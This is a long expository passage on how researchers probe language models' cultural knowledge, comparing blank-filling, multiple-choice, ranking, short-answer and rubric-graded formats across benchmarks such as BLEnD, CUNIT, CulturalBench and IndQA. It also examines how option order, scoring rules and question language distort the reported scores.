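Decoder models are still sensitive to wording. Llama 3 scored 23.0% on the Spanish items about business statistics with one prompt and 5.0% with another. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) replaced only the correct options in a science test with the paraphrases to which the models assigned the highest probability, which raised accuracy by about 8% to 14%. This choice guarantees some gain, but rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by a similar amount. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) also found that training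 a model to follow instructions can make it worse at recalling facts, so a chatbot may fail on blanks that its untuned version could fill.

The results on negation are a less reliable guide to newer models. Kassner and Schütze tested models from 2018 and 2019, and when they trained BERT to tell true sentences from false ones, it learned to judge negated sentences perfectly in an artificial test.

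Scores for encoders and decoders aren't directly comparable. In MALAMUTE, an encoder chooses from a fixed list of terms, while a decoder can write anything and gets credit if the right term appears anywhere in a long answer. A decoder also can't use the words after the blank unless its prompt contains the whole sentence with the blank in place.

Researchers have nevertheless kept using blanks, and some have adapted them to separate the two errors. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives a model the original text up to the missing name. If the model completes the fact in any such context, the paper counts the fact as encoded. The fact counts as known only if the model can also answer questions about it in either direction, however they are worded. For example, a model that names Ukko as the Finnish sky god must also recognize who Ukko is.

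*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of 866 questions about the period from 1831 to 1930, includes fill-in-the-blank questions because a model's training data may contain little nineteenth-century text. Most current benchmarks give such questions little weight because training already measures how well a model predicts missing text, but it does so only for the kinds of text in the training data. Blanks could be useful for the same reason in testing knowledge of many cultures with little text online. *Chronologic* also includes questions that a model should decline to answer, an option that an ordinary blank doesn't offer.

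*Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) has two Mistral decoders fill in the names of Haitian musical groups, authors, festivals and places. A blank can have many correct answers, so the study measures how much the answers vary over repeated attempts and how specific they are to Haiti. The medium-sized model did better on musical groups and authors than on festivals and places, and both models sometimes confused French and Haitian place names. Their answers varied little, which could mean that the models have learned few Haitian names or that they have learned more but keep producing the same ones.

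## Why did probing turn to questions and answers, and how is such a probe built?

Filling in a blank differs little from answering a question when the model writes the missing words itself, as the Mistral models did for Haitian Creole. Most newer tests of cultural knowledge use questions instead of blanks.

### Why researchers began to ask

Decoder models are poorly suited to filling a blank in the middle of a sentence because they can't use the words after it. A question puts all the context before the answer. But a decoder trained only to continue text may respond to a question with another question, as if continuing a list. Instruction tuning, a further round of training on requests paired with good replies, largely removed this problem. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, credit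 instruction tuning with making prompts the more common way to test a model's commonsense.

Questions also allow longer answers. A decoder can write an answer of any length, so researchers don't have to choose a number of blanks. Some knowledge, such as how a guest should behave at a funeral, wouldn't fit in a blank.

The third reason is that the companies behind the best-known chatbots generally sell access to the text a model writes but keep its hidden states private. A classifier needs those hidden states, and ranking the possible words for a blank requires the probability of each word. Shen and colleagues turned all their tests into text generation so they could give the same prompts to GPT-4, through Microsoft's cloud service, and to open models running on their own hardware.

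The drawback of question answering is that researchers see only the model's answers. An answer may be marked wrong because the model lacks the knowledge, but also because it misinterpreted the question, refused to answer or replied in a format that the scoring program couldn't read.

### Questions and answers from people who live there

Building such a test starts with choosing a proxy for culture. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses country or region, and covers 16 of them and 13 languages. North and South Korea share a language, as do Spain and Mexico, so the test can show differences between countries that speak the same language. For every place outside the United States and the United Kingdom, the researchers asked each question in both English and the local language.

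Next, at least two people from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sports, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work. The researchers removed duplicates and turned the rest into 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They then replaced "your country" with the name of each place.

Using the same templates everywhere makes the scores easier to compare but narrows the test. Myung and colleagues removed questions that made sense in only one country, including those with a proper noun from one country. The test therefore covers variations in customs that exist in many places, but leaves out much of what is unique to one place.

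To answer the questions, the researchers recruited people who had spent more than half their lives in the place concerned, though they had to relax this rule for North Korea. Five people answered each question, each giving up to three short answers. If someone chose "I don't know", the researchers discarded the response and asked another person, until they had five valid responses or more than five people had said they didn't know.

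Each question drew about one "I don't know" on average. The average was 1.9 in Northern Nigeria and 0.4 in South Korea, and it was higher for sports and holidays than for other topics. Some of these questions may therefore be about things that matter more to the people who proposed them than to the people who answered.

Other tests rely on other sources, such as Wikipedia or specialists. Residents can report what is usual, but five of them may come from the same town, as sometimes happened in BLEnD. Specialists can explain a custom's history, which ordinary people may not know.

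### What to do when people disagree

Even people from the same place gave different answers. On average, 3.16 of the five respondents to a question gave the most common answer. Myung and colleagues had a local reviewer remove answers from people who had misread the question and merge variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep". They kept the number of votes for each answer.

In the short-answer test, a model's reply is correct if it matches any answer people gave, but in the multiple-choice test, only the answer with the most votes is correct. The researchers dropped a question if every answer had just one vote, because this meant the place had no typical answer.

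Suppose four of the five respondents in one country name fruit as a common snack, two name biscuits and one names yogurt. All three are correct as short answers, but only fruit is correct in the multiple-choice test. If five people in another country each name a different snack, all five count as correct short answers, and the question is left out of the multiple-choice test. So the more people disagree, the more short answers count as correct. The two tests also partly measure different things, since only the short-answer test includes customs with no clear favourite.

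A probe can instead use a smaller proxy, such as a region within a country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) tests knowledge of regional customs within India with 515 questions, including 109 on festivals and rituals. Two people who disagree about "Indian" weddings may each be right about their own region. But covering smaller groups takes more respondents in total, and people within a region can still disagree.

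### Choosing a format

Researchers can test the same knowledge in several formats, which differ in how much help they give the model and how easily a computer can mark the reply.

| Format | What the model returns | How researchers mark it | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | One of several options | Compare it with the correct option | 25% with four options |
| Ranking | Items in order | Compare the order with the correct one | 50% with two items |
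| Short answer | A few words | Look for them in a list of accepted answers | Close to zero |
| Long answer | One or more paragraphs | Add up points for the criteria it meets | Depends on the criteria |

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, but the model sees the correct answer and may find it by eliminating the others. The difficulty depends on the wrong options. Myung and colleagues took their wrong options from other countries' answers to the same question, at most one per country, so a model asked about a country's snacks, for example, couldn't succeed just by recognizing a plausible snack.

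Combining questions with different sets of wrong options produced 37,557 multiple-choice items. Iran has 3,699 of them, but there are only 500 templates, so many items must repeat a question with different options. Some topics are repeated more than others. Holidays and leisure make up 58% of Iran's multiple-choice items but 18% of the short-answer questions, and almost half of the Greek items are about food. A difference between two countries' scores may therefore partly reflect a difference in topics.

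Despite this, the order of the countries was almost the same in both formats. The models' average scores by country in the multiple-choice test and the English short-answer test had a correlation of 0.98. Multiple choice may therefore be enough to find out which countries a model does best on, but it is a weaker measure of how often the model would produce the right answer unaided.

### The bridal veil and the honggaitou

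Ranking is useful for testing how customs relate to each other. Li and colleagues, whose history of probing described the turn to question answering, built a ranking test called CUNIT. In it, a model must choose which of two items from one country is closer in cultural role to an item from another country.

They began with 285 traditional items of clothing and food from ten countries, using Wikipedia articles. The number of items per country ranges from seven for Thailand to 55 for Italy, and no South American country is included. ChatGPT picked out passages about who uses each item, on what occasions, and what it means. People then reduced these passages to a shared list of 164 features, such as "bride", "festival" and "good luck". Each item has four or five features on average.

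Li and colleagues measure how similar two items are by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the two items' sets of features. The upper part counts the features that both have, and the lower part counts those that at least one has. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Their main example compares an American bridal veil with two Chinese items: the honggaitou, a veil that covers a bride's head, and the cheongsam, a dress women wear on special occasions, including weddings.

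| Item | Users | Occasion | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridal veil | female, bride | wedding | good luck, modesty |
| Honggaitou | female, bride | wedding | good luck, happiness |
| Cheongsam | female | wedding | Chinese nationalism |

The bridal veil and the honggaitou have six distinct features between them and share four (female, bride, wedding and good luck), so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. The bridal veil and the cheongsam share only two of six, a similarity of 0.33, so the correct answer is the honggaitou. In some of the published prompts, the cheongsam also has the feature "festival", which lowers its similarity to 2/7, or 0.29, but doesn't change the answer.

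The formula gives every feature the same weight, so "female", which applies to many garments, counts as much as "bride", which is far more informative about a veil's role. The formula also treats related meanings, such as happiness and good luck, as completely different. The answer key therefore depends on both the customs and how the annotators divided up the meanings.

To give each question a reasonably clear answer, Li and colleagues chose sets of three items in which one candidate had a similarity above 0.5 and the other below 0.5. This produced 1,425 triplets, 700 of clothing and 725 of food. They grouped the triplets by the difference between the two similarities, expecting those with a small difference to be harder.

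They then tested GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 2 (LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B), and two people from China. In one version, the prompt listed each item's features, while the other gave only the items' names, which better tests what the model already knows. The table shows accuracy in the names-only version with the simplest prompt.

| Triplets | Difference | People | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
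| Clothing | Large | 93.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% | 40.0% |
| Clothing | Middle | 88.7% | 50.8% | 46.6% | 39.1% |
| Clothing | Small | 66.5% | 48.4% | 46.4% | 40.3% |
| Food | Large | 91.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 42.3% |
| Food | Middle | 64.4% | 68.8% | 50.2% | 40.7% |
| Food | Small | 67.6% | 54.2% | 48.5% | 43.7% |

On clothing, GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, while people usually found the right answer when the difference was large. People agreed with the answer key on only about two thirds of the triplets when the difference was small. On the middle group of food triplets, GPT-3.5 did better than they did. Some answers in the key may be debatable, or hard for two people from China to judge when the foods are Italian and Nigerian.

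When the prompt listed the features, a model could in principle answer by counting overlaps, without knowing anything about the items. In this version, the two people correctly answered all the clothing triplets with a large difference, but GPT-3.5 scored only 50.1%. A low score on CUNIT can therefore come from difficulty with the comparison itself.

### How can a model score 30% with two options?

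LLaMA-7B often scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. When Li and colleagues added a worked example to the prompt but no features, it scored 26.6%, 29.9% and 31.7% on the three groups of clothing triplets. These scores are too low to be due to chance, and always choosing the first item wouldn't explain them either. The published percentages fit only if each triplet counts twice, presumably once with the items in each order, so a model that always chose the first item would score exactly 50%.

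The most likely explanation is the format of the replies. Li and colleagues told the models to write the two items with a "greater than" or "less than" sign between them to show which was more similar to the third. They don't give an explicit rule for replies in another form, but their error analysis counts these as mistakes, and they found that LLaMA-7B followed the format poorly. In one example, the correct order was "Soubane cloth > Isiagu", and the model wrote "Soubane cloth > Honggaitou > Isiagu". This reply put the right item first but also included Honggaitou, the third item, and Li and colleagues counted it as an error.

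If unreadable replies count as wrong, then

score = v × a

where v is the share of replies that are readable and a is the accuracy among them. A model that guesses (a = 0.5) and gives a readable reply 60% of the time (v = 0.6) scores 30%. So would a model that knows the answer 75% of the time but gives a readable reply only 40% of the time. The score alone can't tell these two apart, although the second model knows much more. It also can't tell either of them from a model that always follows the format but consistently picks the less similar item.

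That last case is possible too. GPT-3.5, which followed the format best, scored only 24.6% on one version of the food test, where the prompt hid the items' names and included a worked example with reasoning. The published example for clothing is about a Korean man's hat but mistakenly lists the features of the honggaitou, and by these features its answer is wrong. If the actual prompts contained the same mistake, they would have shown the models how to choose the less similar item. The example without features, used when LLaMA-7B scored 26.6%, doesn't have this problem.

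In some tests, Shen and colleagues instead excluded unreadable replies, dividing the number of correct replies by the number of valid ones. The guessing model above would then score 50% instead of 30%. But a score based on few valid replies can be extreme. When asked whether general truths such as "water freezes into ice when cooled" hold in a given country, Falcon-40B, an open model, scored 100% for India in Hindi and 0% for Iran in Farsi, with fewer than half of its replies valid in each case. Reporting both v and a would avoid this problem, since readers could see how often the model followed the instructions and how often it was right when it did.

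### From blanks to questions with the same facts

In another test, Shen and colleagues reused the facts in *GeoMLAMA*, which cover five countries, and told the models to fill in the blank from a list of options. For example, a model had to say which side of a car the driver's seat is on in China, choosing from "right, left, front, back". A reply counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. This rule accepts answers written as whole sentences, but it would also accept a reply that mentioned every option.

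GPT-4 scored 81% to 85% in English on the United States, China and India, but only 44% on Iran and 53% on Kenya. Guessing would score about 25%. These results are for a 2023 version of the model, so they are mainly of historical interest.

GPT-3.5 did best in English, averaging 69% over the five countries, compared with 61% in Chinese, 53% in Persian (Farsi), 51% in Swahili and 42% in Hindi. In the original fill-in-the-blank test, Farsi had often given the best results, even for the United States, but here it beat English only for Iran, by one point. In some cases, the models could barely do the task in another language. Falcon-40B scored 62% on India in English and 0% in Hindi. The facts were the same in both languages, so the gap must reflect the language or format of the test as well as any lack of knowledge.

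Shen and colleagues also reversed the question, as a classifier test does, by giving a statement about a custom and hiding the country. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 45% for Kenya to 90% for India. However, some statements identified the country more clearly than others. One that calls Ayurveda a traditional system of medicine clearly refers to India, but "[blank] spend a lot of money on clothes every year", with "Americans" as the answer, could describe people in many countries.

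In the last two tests, the researchers used general truths to see whether models treat some countries as the default. When they asked models whether a statement was true in a particular country, every statement was true, so a model that always answered "true" would get full marks. In English, Falcon-7B scored 99% or 100% for every country, while GPT-4 scored 87% or 88%, but Falcon-7B's higher score doesn't necessarily mean it knew more.

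In the other test, the researchers asked the models in which of the five countries a statement such as "Accidents can happen to anyone" was most likely to be true. Together, the models named the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya. Because the statements are true everywhere, this shows that the models tend to favour some countries, not that they lack knowledge of the others.

### Short answers in 2024 and 2026

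In the first short-answer results on BLEnD, scores averaged over 16 models ranged from 79.2% for the United States to 12.2% for Ethiopia, with questions in the local language. GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored 31.6 points higher on South Korea than on North Korea, though both sets of questions were in Korean.

Models did better in the local language than in English when they had plenty of text in that language to learn from, as with Spanish and Chinese. They did better in English for places whose languages have less text, such as Azerbaijan, West Java and Ethiopia.

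Myung and colleagues had people examine a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers. Almost half of those about Ethiopia were stereotypes. For West Java, the model often answered questions about food with "seblak", a well-known local dish, regardless of the specific question. Its wrong answers about North Korea mostly described South Korea. A multiple-choice test would have revealed these patterns only if the researchers had happened to include such wrong answers among the options.

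*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 33 combinations of language and place, including Irish in Ireland and Tamil in Sri Lanka, for a competition for language software. On the new questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5% on short answers and 92.7% on multiple choice. The table gives its results for six of the new places.

| Place | Short answer, local language | Short answer, English | Multiple choice, English |
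|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt (Arabic) | 64.6% | 58.2% | 94.3% |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.9% |
| France (French) | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.4% |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4% | 54.0% | 89.0% |
| Ecuador (Spanish) | 53.2% | 61.2% | 99.2% |

GPT-4.1 answered almost all the Ecuador questions correctly when given answer options, but in English it produced an accepted short answer only about 60% of the time. The earlier pattern across languages still partly holds. Of the 13 new places with short-answer results in both English and the local language, eight had better results in the local language and five in English. Ecuador, where the local language tested was Spanish, is one of the five, so the amount of text in a language can't be the only cause.

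The best competition entry on short answers also averaged 59.5%. It used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2-chat, and looked up passages about the place before answering. Its score therefore combines what the model has learned with what it can look up, so the system isn't strictly a probe. One team found that looking things up improved results for Japan and Ethiopia but could lower them for the United States and the United Kingdom. On multiple choice, the best-ranked entry averaged 94.8%, only two points above GPT-4.1. It had GPT-5-mini reason step by step, compared its answers across places and settled the remaining disagreements through a debate between three copies of a model.

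A short-answer score of 59.5% may understate what the model knows, because the scoring program accepts only exact matches with the listed answers, after allowing for things like accents and word endings. When one team had people mark its system's Persian answers, the score was 18 points higher than the program's. Exact matching could also explain the low score for Arabic in Morocco if respondents wrote in the local dialect and the model replied in standard Arabic.

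Ousidhoum and colleagues chose not to use a looser comparison based on meaning. Such a comparison might count a croissant and a slice of cake as matching answers, even when the question is which of them people eat for breakfast. They also count "fruit" and "mango" as different answers, whereas Keleg and Magdy's fill-in-the-blank test accepted a broader term for a narrower one. Neither rule suits every question, since "fruit" may be a complete answer to a question about snacks but too vague for one about a region's most famous crop.

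The researchers reported results on the new questions because models may have learned the old answers, which had been public since 2024. Some entries answered every old question about China correctly in Chinese, and some nearly did the same for Ethiopia in Amharic. Since even good answers often fail an exact match, a perfect score is hard to explain unless the model had seen the accepted wordings. Outsiders can't confirm that it had, but the possibility means that higher scores on the old questions may not reflect greater cultural knowledge.

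### Long answers and rubrics

To test whether a model understands what a custom means to people, researchers need longer answers and a more flexible way to mark them. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of this kind, with 2,278 questions about India in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The topics include food, architecture and law.

OpenAI worked with 261 specialists, among them journalists, linguists and artists. For every question, they wrote an ideal answer and a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should include or avoid. Each criterion carries a number of points according to its importance. Another language model then checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

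score = Σ pᵢcᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the number of points for a criterion and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the question is why people in Indonesia don't open a present in front of the giver. The rubric might award five points for explaining what waiting means to the giver, three for saying when people do open the present, and two for not claiming that every Indonesian follows the custom. An answer that does only the first and last scores 7 out of 10.

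The rubric gives the grading model the relevant facts, so the model doesn't need to know the culture as well as the specialists do. But the grade still depends on the model's instructions. In *Common to Whom?*, a Gemini model compares each answer with a reference answer and accepts it only if every detail in the answer appears in the reference. It may accept "clay stove" for the local word "chulha", but reject an answer that adds a true and useful fact. Under Shen and colleagues' rule, the extra fact would not have affected the grade.

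To make the test hard, OpenAI also tried each question on its strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. At launch in November 2025, GPT-5 had the highest score, 34.9%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 34.3%, according to Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site. GPT-4o scored 20.3% and the older GPT-4 Turbo 12.1%.

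Because of this selection, 34.9% is not an estimate of how much GPT-5 knows about India. A model that answered 90% of the specialists' original questions well would still score low on a test made up mostly of the other 10%. The selection can also distort comparisons between companies, as OpenAI points out, because it targeted the weaknesses of OpenAI's models and not of Google's. OpenAI adds that the questions differ between languages, so a higher score in Tamil than in Bengali wouldn't show that a model was better at Tamil.

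Skill in a language is separate from cultural knowledge. GPT-5 scored 91 on Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language* ranking, which measures reasoning in Hindi, and the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94. A model can therefore reason well in Hindi and still miss most of what specialists look for in an answer about Indian culture, at least on questions chosen for their difficulty.

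## How much of a question-answering score comes from the format?

In the SemEval competition, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% on new multiple-choice questions but 59.5% when it wrote short answers. The model's knowledge was the same in both tests, so much of the difference must come from the format and the marking. Researchers can measure such effects by asking the same question and changing one feature at a time, such as the order of the options or the language.

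### Letters and positions

Models tend to favour certain letters in a multiple-choice test, regardless of the options' content. Didenko and colleagues review an experiment by Zheng and colleagues on a balanced set of 1,000 questions. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and compared the options' text instead, GPT-3.5's choices became much more even, but accuracy fell by 2.1 points on one benchmark and 7.0 on another.

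The usual remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders. Suppose a model has to choose between Ukko and Perun as the Finnish sky god. It gives Ukko a probability of 0.8 when Ukko is option A, but only 0.4 when Ukko is option B, so it answers correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other. If c is its preference for Ukko over Perun and b is its preference for A over B, and the two simply add up, then

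Ukko first: c + b = log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

Ukko second: c − b = log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41

The average of the two results is c, or 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62 for Ukko. The model leans towards the right answer, but its preference for the letter A (0.90) is almost twice as strong.

With many commercial models, researchers can only count answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 two-option questions and picks A for the rest. It scores 100% if the right answer is always A and 60% if it is always B. Asking every question with the options in both orders gives an average of 80%, the same as if the model had guessed at random on the other 40. Counting only the questions it gets right in both orders gives 60%, the share it knows. If the model did guess at random on the other 40, it would get about 10 of them right in both orders, so this stricter count would still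 be too high, at about 70%.

Four options can appear in 24 orders, but researchers often use only four of those orders. In this method, called cyclic permutation, the first option moves to the end and the others move up one place, until every option has appeared once under each letter. Cyclic permutation raised accuracy by 4.9 points in one of Zheng and colleagues' tests. In an experiment described in *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), with 20 options per question, reordering the options changed 33% of the answers. Averaging over the rotated lists and correcting for the model's bias toward certain labels reduced this to 18% or less.

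*Bits or permutations?* (2026) distinguishes this share, the flip rate, from positional skew, which measures how unevenly a model picks the letters on the questions where its answer changes. An unsure model may have a high flip rate without favouring any letter. The paper also mentions a test of four commercial models that could detect position bias only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models were right so often that the order of the options rarely mattered. Position bias may therefore distort comparisons between countries, because it can affect the score more for a country the model knows moderately well than for one it knows almost perfectly.

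Repeating a question with the options in the same order doesn't solve the problem. Didenko and colleagues gave their models each scenario at least 30 times, with sampling randomness set to a minimum, and the typical model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time. A model that preferred one position would also repeat its answers.

### Ruling out the wrong options

Even when the order of the options is balanced, a model can find the right one by eliminating the others. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined this by asking the same 1,227 questions in two formats. The questions cover 45 countries and regions, and their writers revised them to be harder for a chatbot. Five other people from each place then marked the options they considered correct, and the researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer.

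In the first format, the model picks one of four options. In the second, it sees the options one at a time and says whether each is true or false. It gets credit for a question only if all four judgements are right, so the score from guessing is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

| | Multiple choice | True or false, all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 6.25% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 61.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o | 88.8% | 61.5% |
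| People | 92.4% | 92.6% |

Some of GPT-4o's 27-point drop comes from the lower chance of guessing correctly. A common correction is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. It gives GPT-4o 85% in the first format and 59% in the second, so guessing of this simple kind explains very little of the drop.

The strict scoring rule, which requires a model to judge all four options correctly, explains more. If a model judged 88.6% of the options correctly and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right 61.5% of the time. The strictness is justified because most questions have one right option and three wrong ones, so a model that always answered "false" would judge about three quarters of the options correctly without knowing anything.

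The two formats also require different knowledge. One question asks what Singaporeans often add to the end of a sentence to show exasperation, with the options "yah", "yo", "eh" and "leh". In the multiple-choice format, the model only has to rate "leh" as more likely than the other options. In the true-or-false format, it must also reject "yah", which it may associate just as strongly with Singaporean speech.

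Chiu and colleagues then showed that a program could score 40.4%, better than chance, without reading the question. They used a model that converts text into lists of numbers reflecting its meaning, and picked the option whose list was most similar to that of the country's name. This shows that the options themselves contain clues to the answer, though it doesn't prove that chatbots use the same shortcut.

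Eighty-six of the questions had more than one correct option. For example, people in China use both chopsticks and spoons. GPT-4o's true-or-false score was about 20 points lower on these questions than on the rest, while people's scores differed by only 2.2 points. A test that accepts only one option would miss this weakness, because a model could do well by knowing only the most typical custom.

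### Wrong answers from neighbouring countries

Another way to keep models from answering by elimination is to use hard negatives, which are especially tempting wrong options. In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) made two sets of them for questions about 14 of the places in BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge. As in BLEnD's own multiple-choice test, the wrong options were answers from other places, but the researchers controlled which kinds of place they came from.

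In the first set, the three wrong options came from places whose languages have large, medium and small amounts of digital text. In the second, one wrong option came from the same part of the world as the right answer and two came from elsewhere. For a question about a popular family game in China, for example, a tempting wrong answer is yutnori, a Korean board game. The researchers shuffled the options and left out the letters that label them. The table shows how three models with seven or eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers) answered the second set.

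| Model | Right answer | Answer from the same region | Each answer from another region | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 43% | 20% | 18% | 2% |
| Aya Expanse | 35% | 19% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 | 44% | 20% | 16% | 5% |

The models were right less than half the time, but they chose the neighbour's answer only two to four points more often than each of the other wrong answers. Confusion with neighbouring countries therefore explains only a small part of their mistakes. On questions about Assam, Azerbaijan, Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse did even worse, yet they didn't favour the neighbour's answer at all. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models know too little about these places to confuse them with others systematically. Hard negatives may therefore mislead a model most when it already knows something about the region.

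When the same models wrote their own answers to BLEnD questions in English, they scored 46% to 48%, slightly higher than with these options. So multiple choice isn't always the easier format, partly because BLEnD's written test accepts more than one answer. Some hard negatives may also be partly right. If many Chinese families play Monopoly, for instance, a model that picks it over the listed answer isn't entirely wrong. A careful test would have local people check that each hard negative is wrong for their country.

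### Forced choices and free answers

Researchers can also remove the answer options instead of improving them. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) tested four ways of asking five models survey questions about values. Each model had to answer as an educated, married, middle-class man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States.

The first method required the model to choose one of the survey's options, and the second reversed their order. The third gave no options but told the model to take a clear stance. The fourth invited it to answer freely. GPT-4o then matched each free answer to the closest survey option.

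They scored the answers in two ways. One counts only exact matches with the survey result. The other gives partial credit on questions with a scale:

credit = 1 − |y′ − y| / (q − 1)

where y′ is the model's answer, y is the survey's and q is the number of points on the scale. If the survey result is 3 on a ten-point scale and the model answers 5, it gets 0.78. The table averages the five models' results on ten questions from the World Values Survey, asked in English.

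| Method | Germany, partial credit | Bangladesh, partial credit | United States, partial credit | All three, partial credit | All three, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 69.2% | 72.8% | 58.6% | 66.8% | 43.3% |
| Forced choice, reversed | 70.9% | 72.9% | 55.1% | 66.3% | 35.3% |
| No options, clear stance | 60.4% | 77.6% | 68.8% | 68.9% | 37.3% |
| No options, free expression | 72.4% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 70.3% | 40.0% |

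Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match a country's values better when the format constrains them less. With partial credit, free expression scored about three points higher, but forced choice in the original order produced the most exact matches.

Partial credit favors answers near the middle of the scale. A model that always answered 5 on a ten-point scale would score at least 0.44 on every question without knowing anything about the country. This is a realistic worry because *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave very similar answers for different countries, mostly close to the middle of the scale.

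The averages also hide large changes in both directions. Reversing the options lowered GPT-4's partial-credit score for the United States from 73.9% to 49.4%, but raised Mistral Large 2's score for Bangladesh from 56.7% to 75.6%. With only ten questions, a few changed answers can make one model look much better or worse than another.

Kabir and colleagues repeated the comparison with Hofstede's questionnaire, also in English. For the United States, free expression raised the average correlation with the survey from 0.35 to 0.75. For Bangladesh, the correlation stayed at 0.38, and for Germany it rose from −0.28 to about zero. The benefit of a freer format may therefore depend on the country.

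Free answers also allow a model to avoid the question. About 5% of the free answers for Germany and 7% of those for the United States took no position that GPT-4o could classify, mostly on the importance of God and on abortion. All the answers for Bangladesh took a position. Kabir and colleagues think the difference reflects the more secular and individualistic values of Germany and the United States. The models may also have been trained to stay neutral on controversial topics, though this wouldn't explain the result for Bangladesh.

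Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind survey methods: that a model's answers don't depend on the design of the test, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. None held up well. Answers were unstable when the presentation changed, results on one set of issues didn't carry over to others, and models responded erratically to prompts. Because of the second failure, a few survey topics can't stand in for a whole culture, even in a test with a perfect format.

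One source of this instability may be a tendency to agree. Didenko and colleagues describe a study by Meyer and colleagues in which 56 models completed 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agree that they are talkative tend to disagree that they are quiet, but models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Meyer and colleagues estimate that such response habits account for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. A survey can detect this tendency only if it includes opposing statements.

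### English or the local language

The language of a question is another part of the format. In short-answer tests such as BLEnD, models often did better in the local language if plenty of text was available in it. Two studies in which models wrote more freely found that English had more of an advantage.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEval*, asked seven models for short texts about everyday scenes, such as a person from China having dinner. They collected 500 texts for each combination of 13 languages, 19 countries and regions, and six topics. GPT-4o-mini picked out the dishes, books and other items, and a program looked them up in Wikidata. One of their measures, cultural specificity, is the share of these items that come from the country in question.

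Naming the country increased this share most in English for nearly all the countries and models, but the starting shares differed between languages. When the prompt named no country, 5.6% of the items in Llama 3.1 8B's Turkish texts were Turkish, compared with none in its English texts. Naming Turkey added about 12 percentage points in Turkish and 13 in English, so the final share was higher in Turkish, at about 18% compared with 13%. For Germany, the final share was also higher in German than in English, but for India, South Korea and Spain it was still higher in English.

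On another measure, the number of different items, the local language did better on average (26.5 against 23.6), though with many exceptions. Even for the most consistent model, only about 21% of the items appeared in both languages when it wrote about the same topic and country. A test in a single language would therefore miss much of what a model can say about a country.

The scoring may have favored English. The program searched for an item's name in the language of the text and, if it found nothing, in English. A Thai dish with no Thai name in Wikidata may therefore be missing from the Thai results but still appear in the English ones.

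In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write chains of "if-then" statements about breakfast, weddings, funerals and other parts of daily life in five countries. For each country, two native speakers judged whether the statements were correct, whether they were specific to the country, and whether the chains made sense. The table gives the share of positive judgements.

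| Country | Language | Correct | Specific to the country | Coherent chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | English | 86.9% | 80.8% | 70.2% |
| China | Chinese | 85.2% | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| Egypt | English | 89.2% | 56.9% | 96.1% |
| Egypt | Standard Arabic | 82.8% | 13.4% | 89.9% |
| Japan | English | 88.3% | 72.7% | 42.9% |
| Japan | Japanese | 83.4% | 55.9% | 63.9% |
| Indonesia | English | 81.0% | 40.0% | 72.2% |
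| Indonesia | Indonesian | 70.7% | 42.1% | 73.9% |
| England | English | 96.6% | 40.0% | 82.9% |

English did better on correctness for all four countries where Tonga and colleagues compared languages. They attribute English's advantage to the smaller amount of training text in the other languages. The correctness results, where the largest gap was for Indonesian, fit this explanation.

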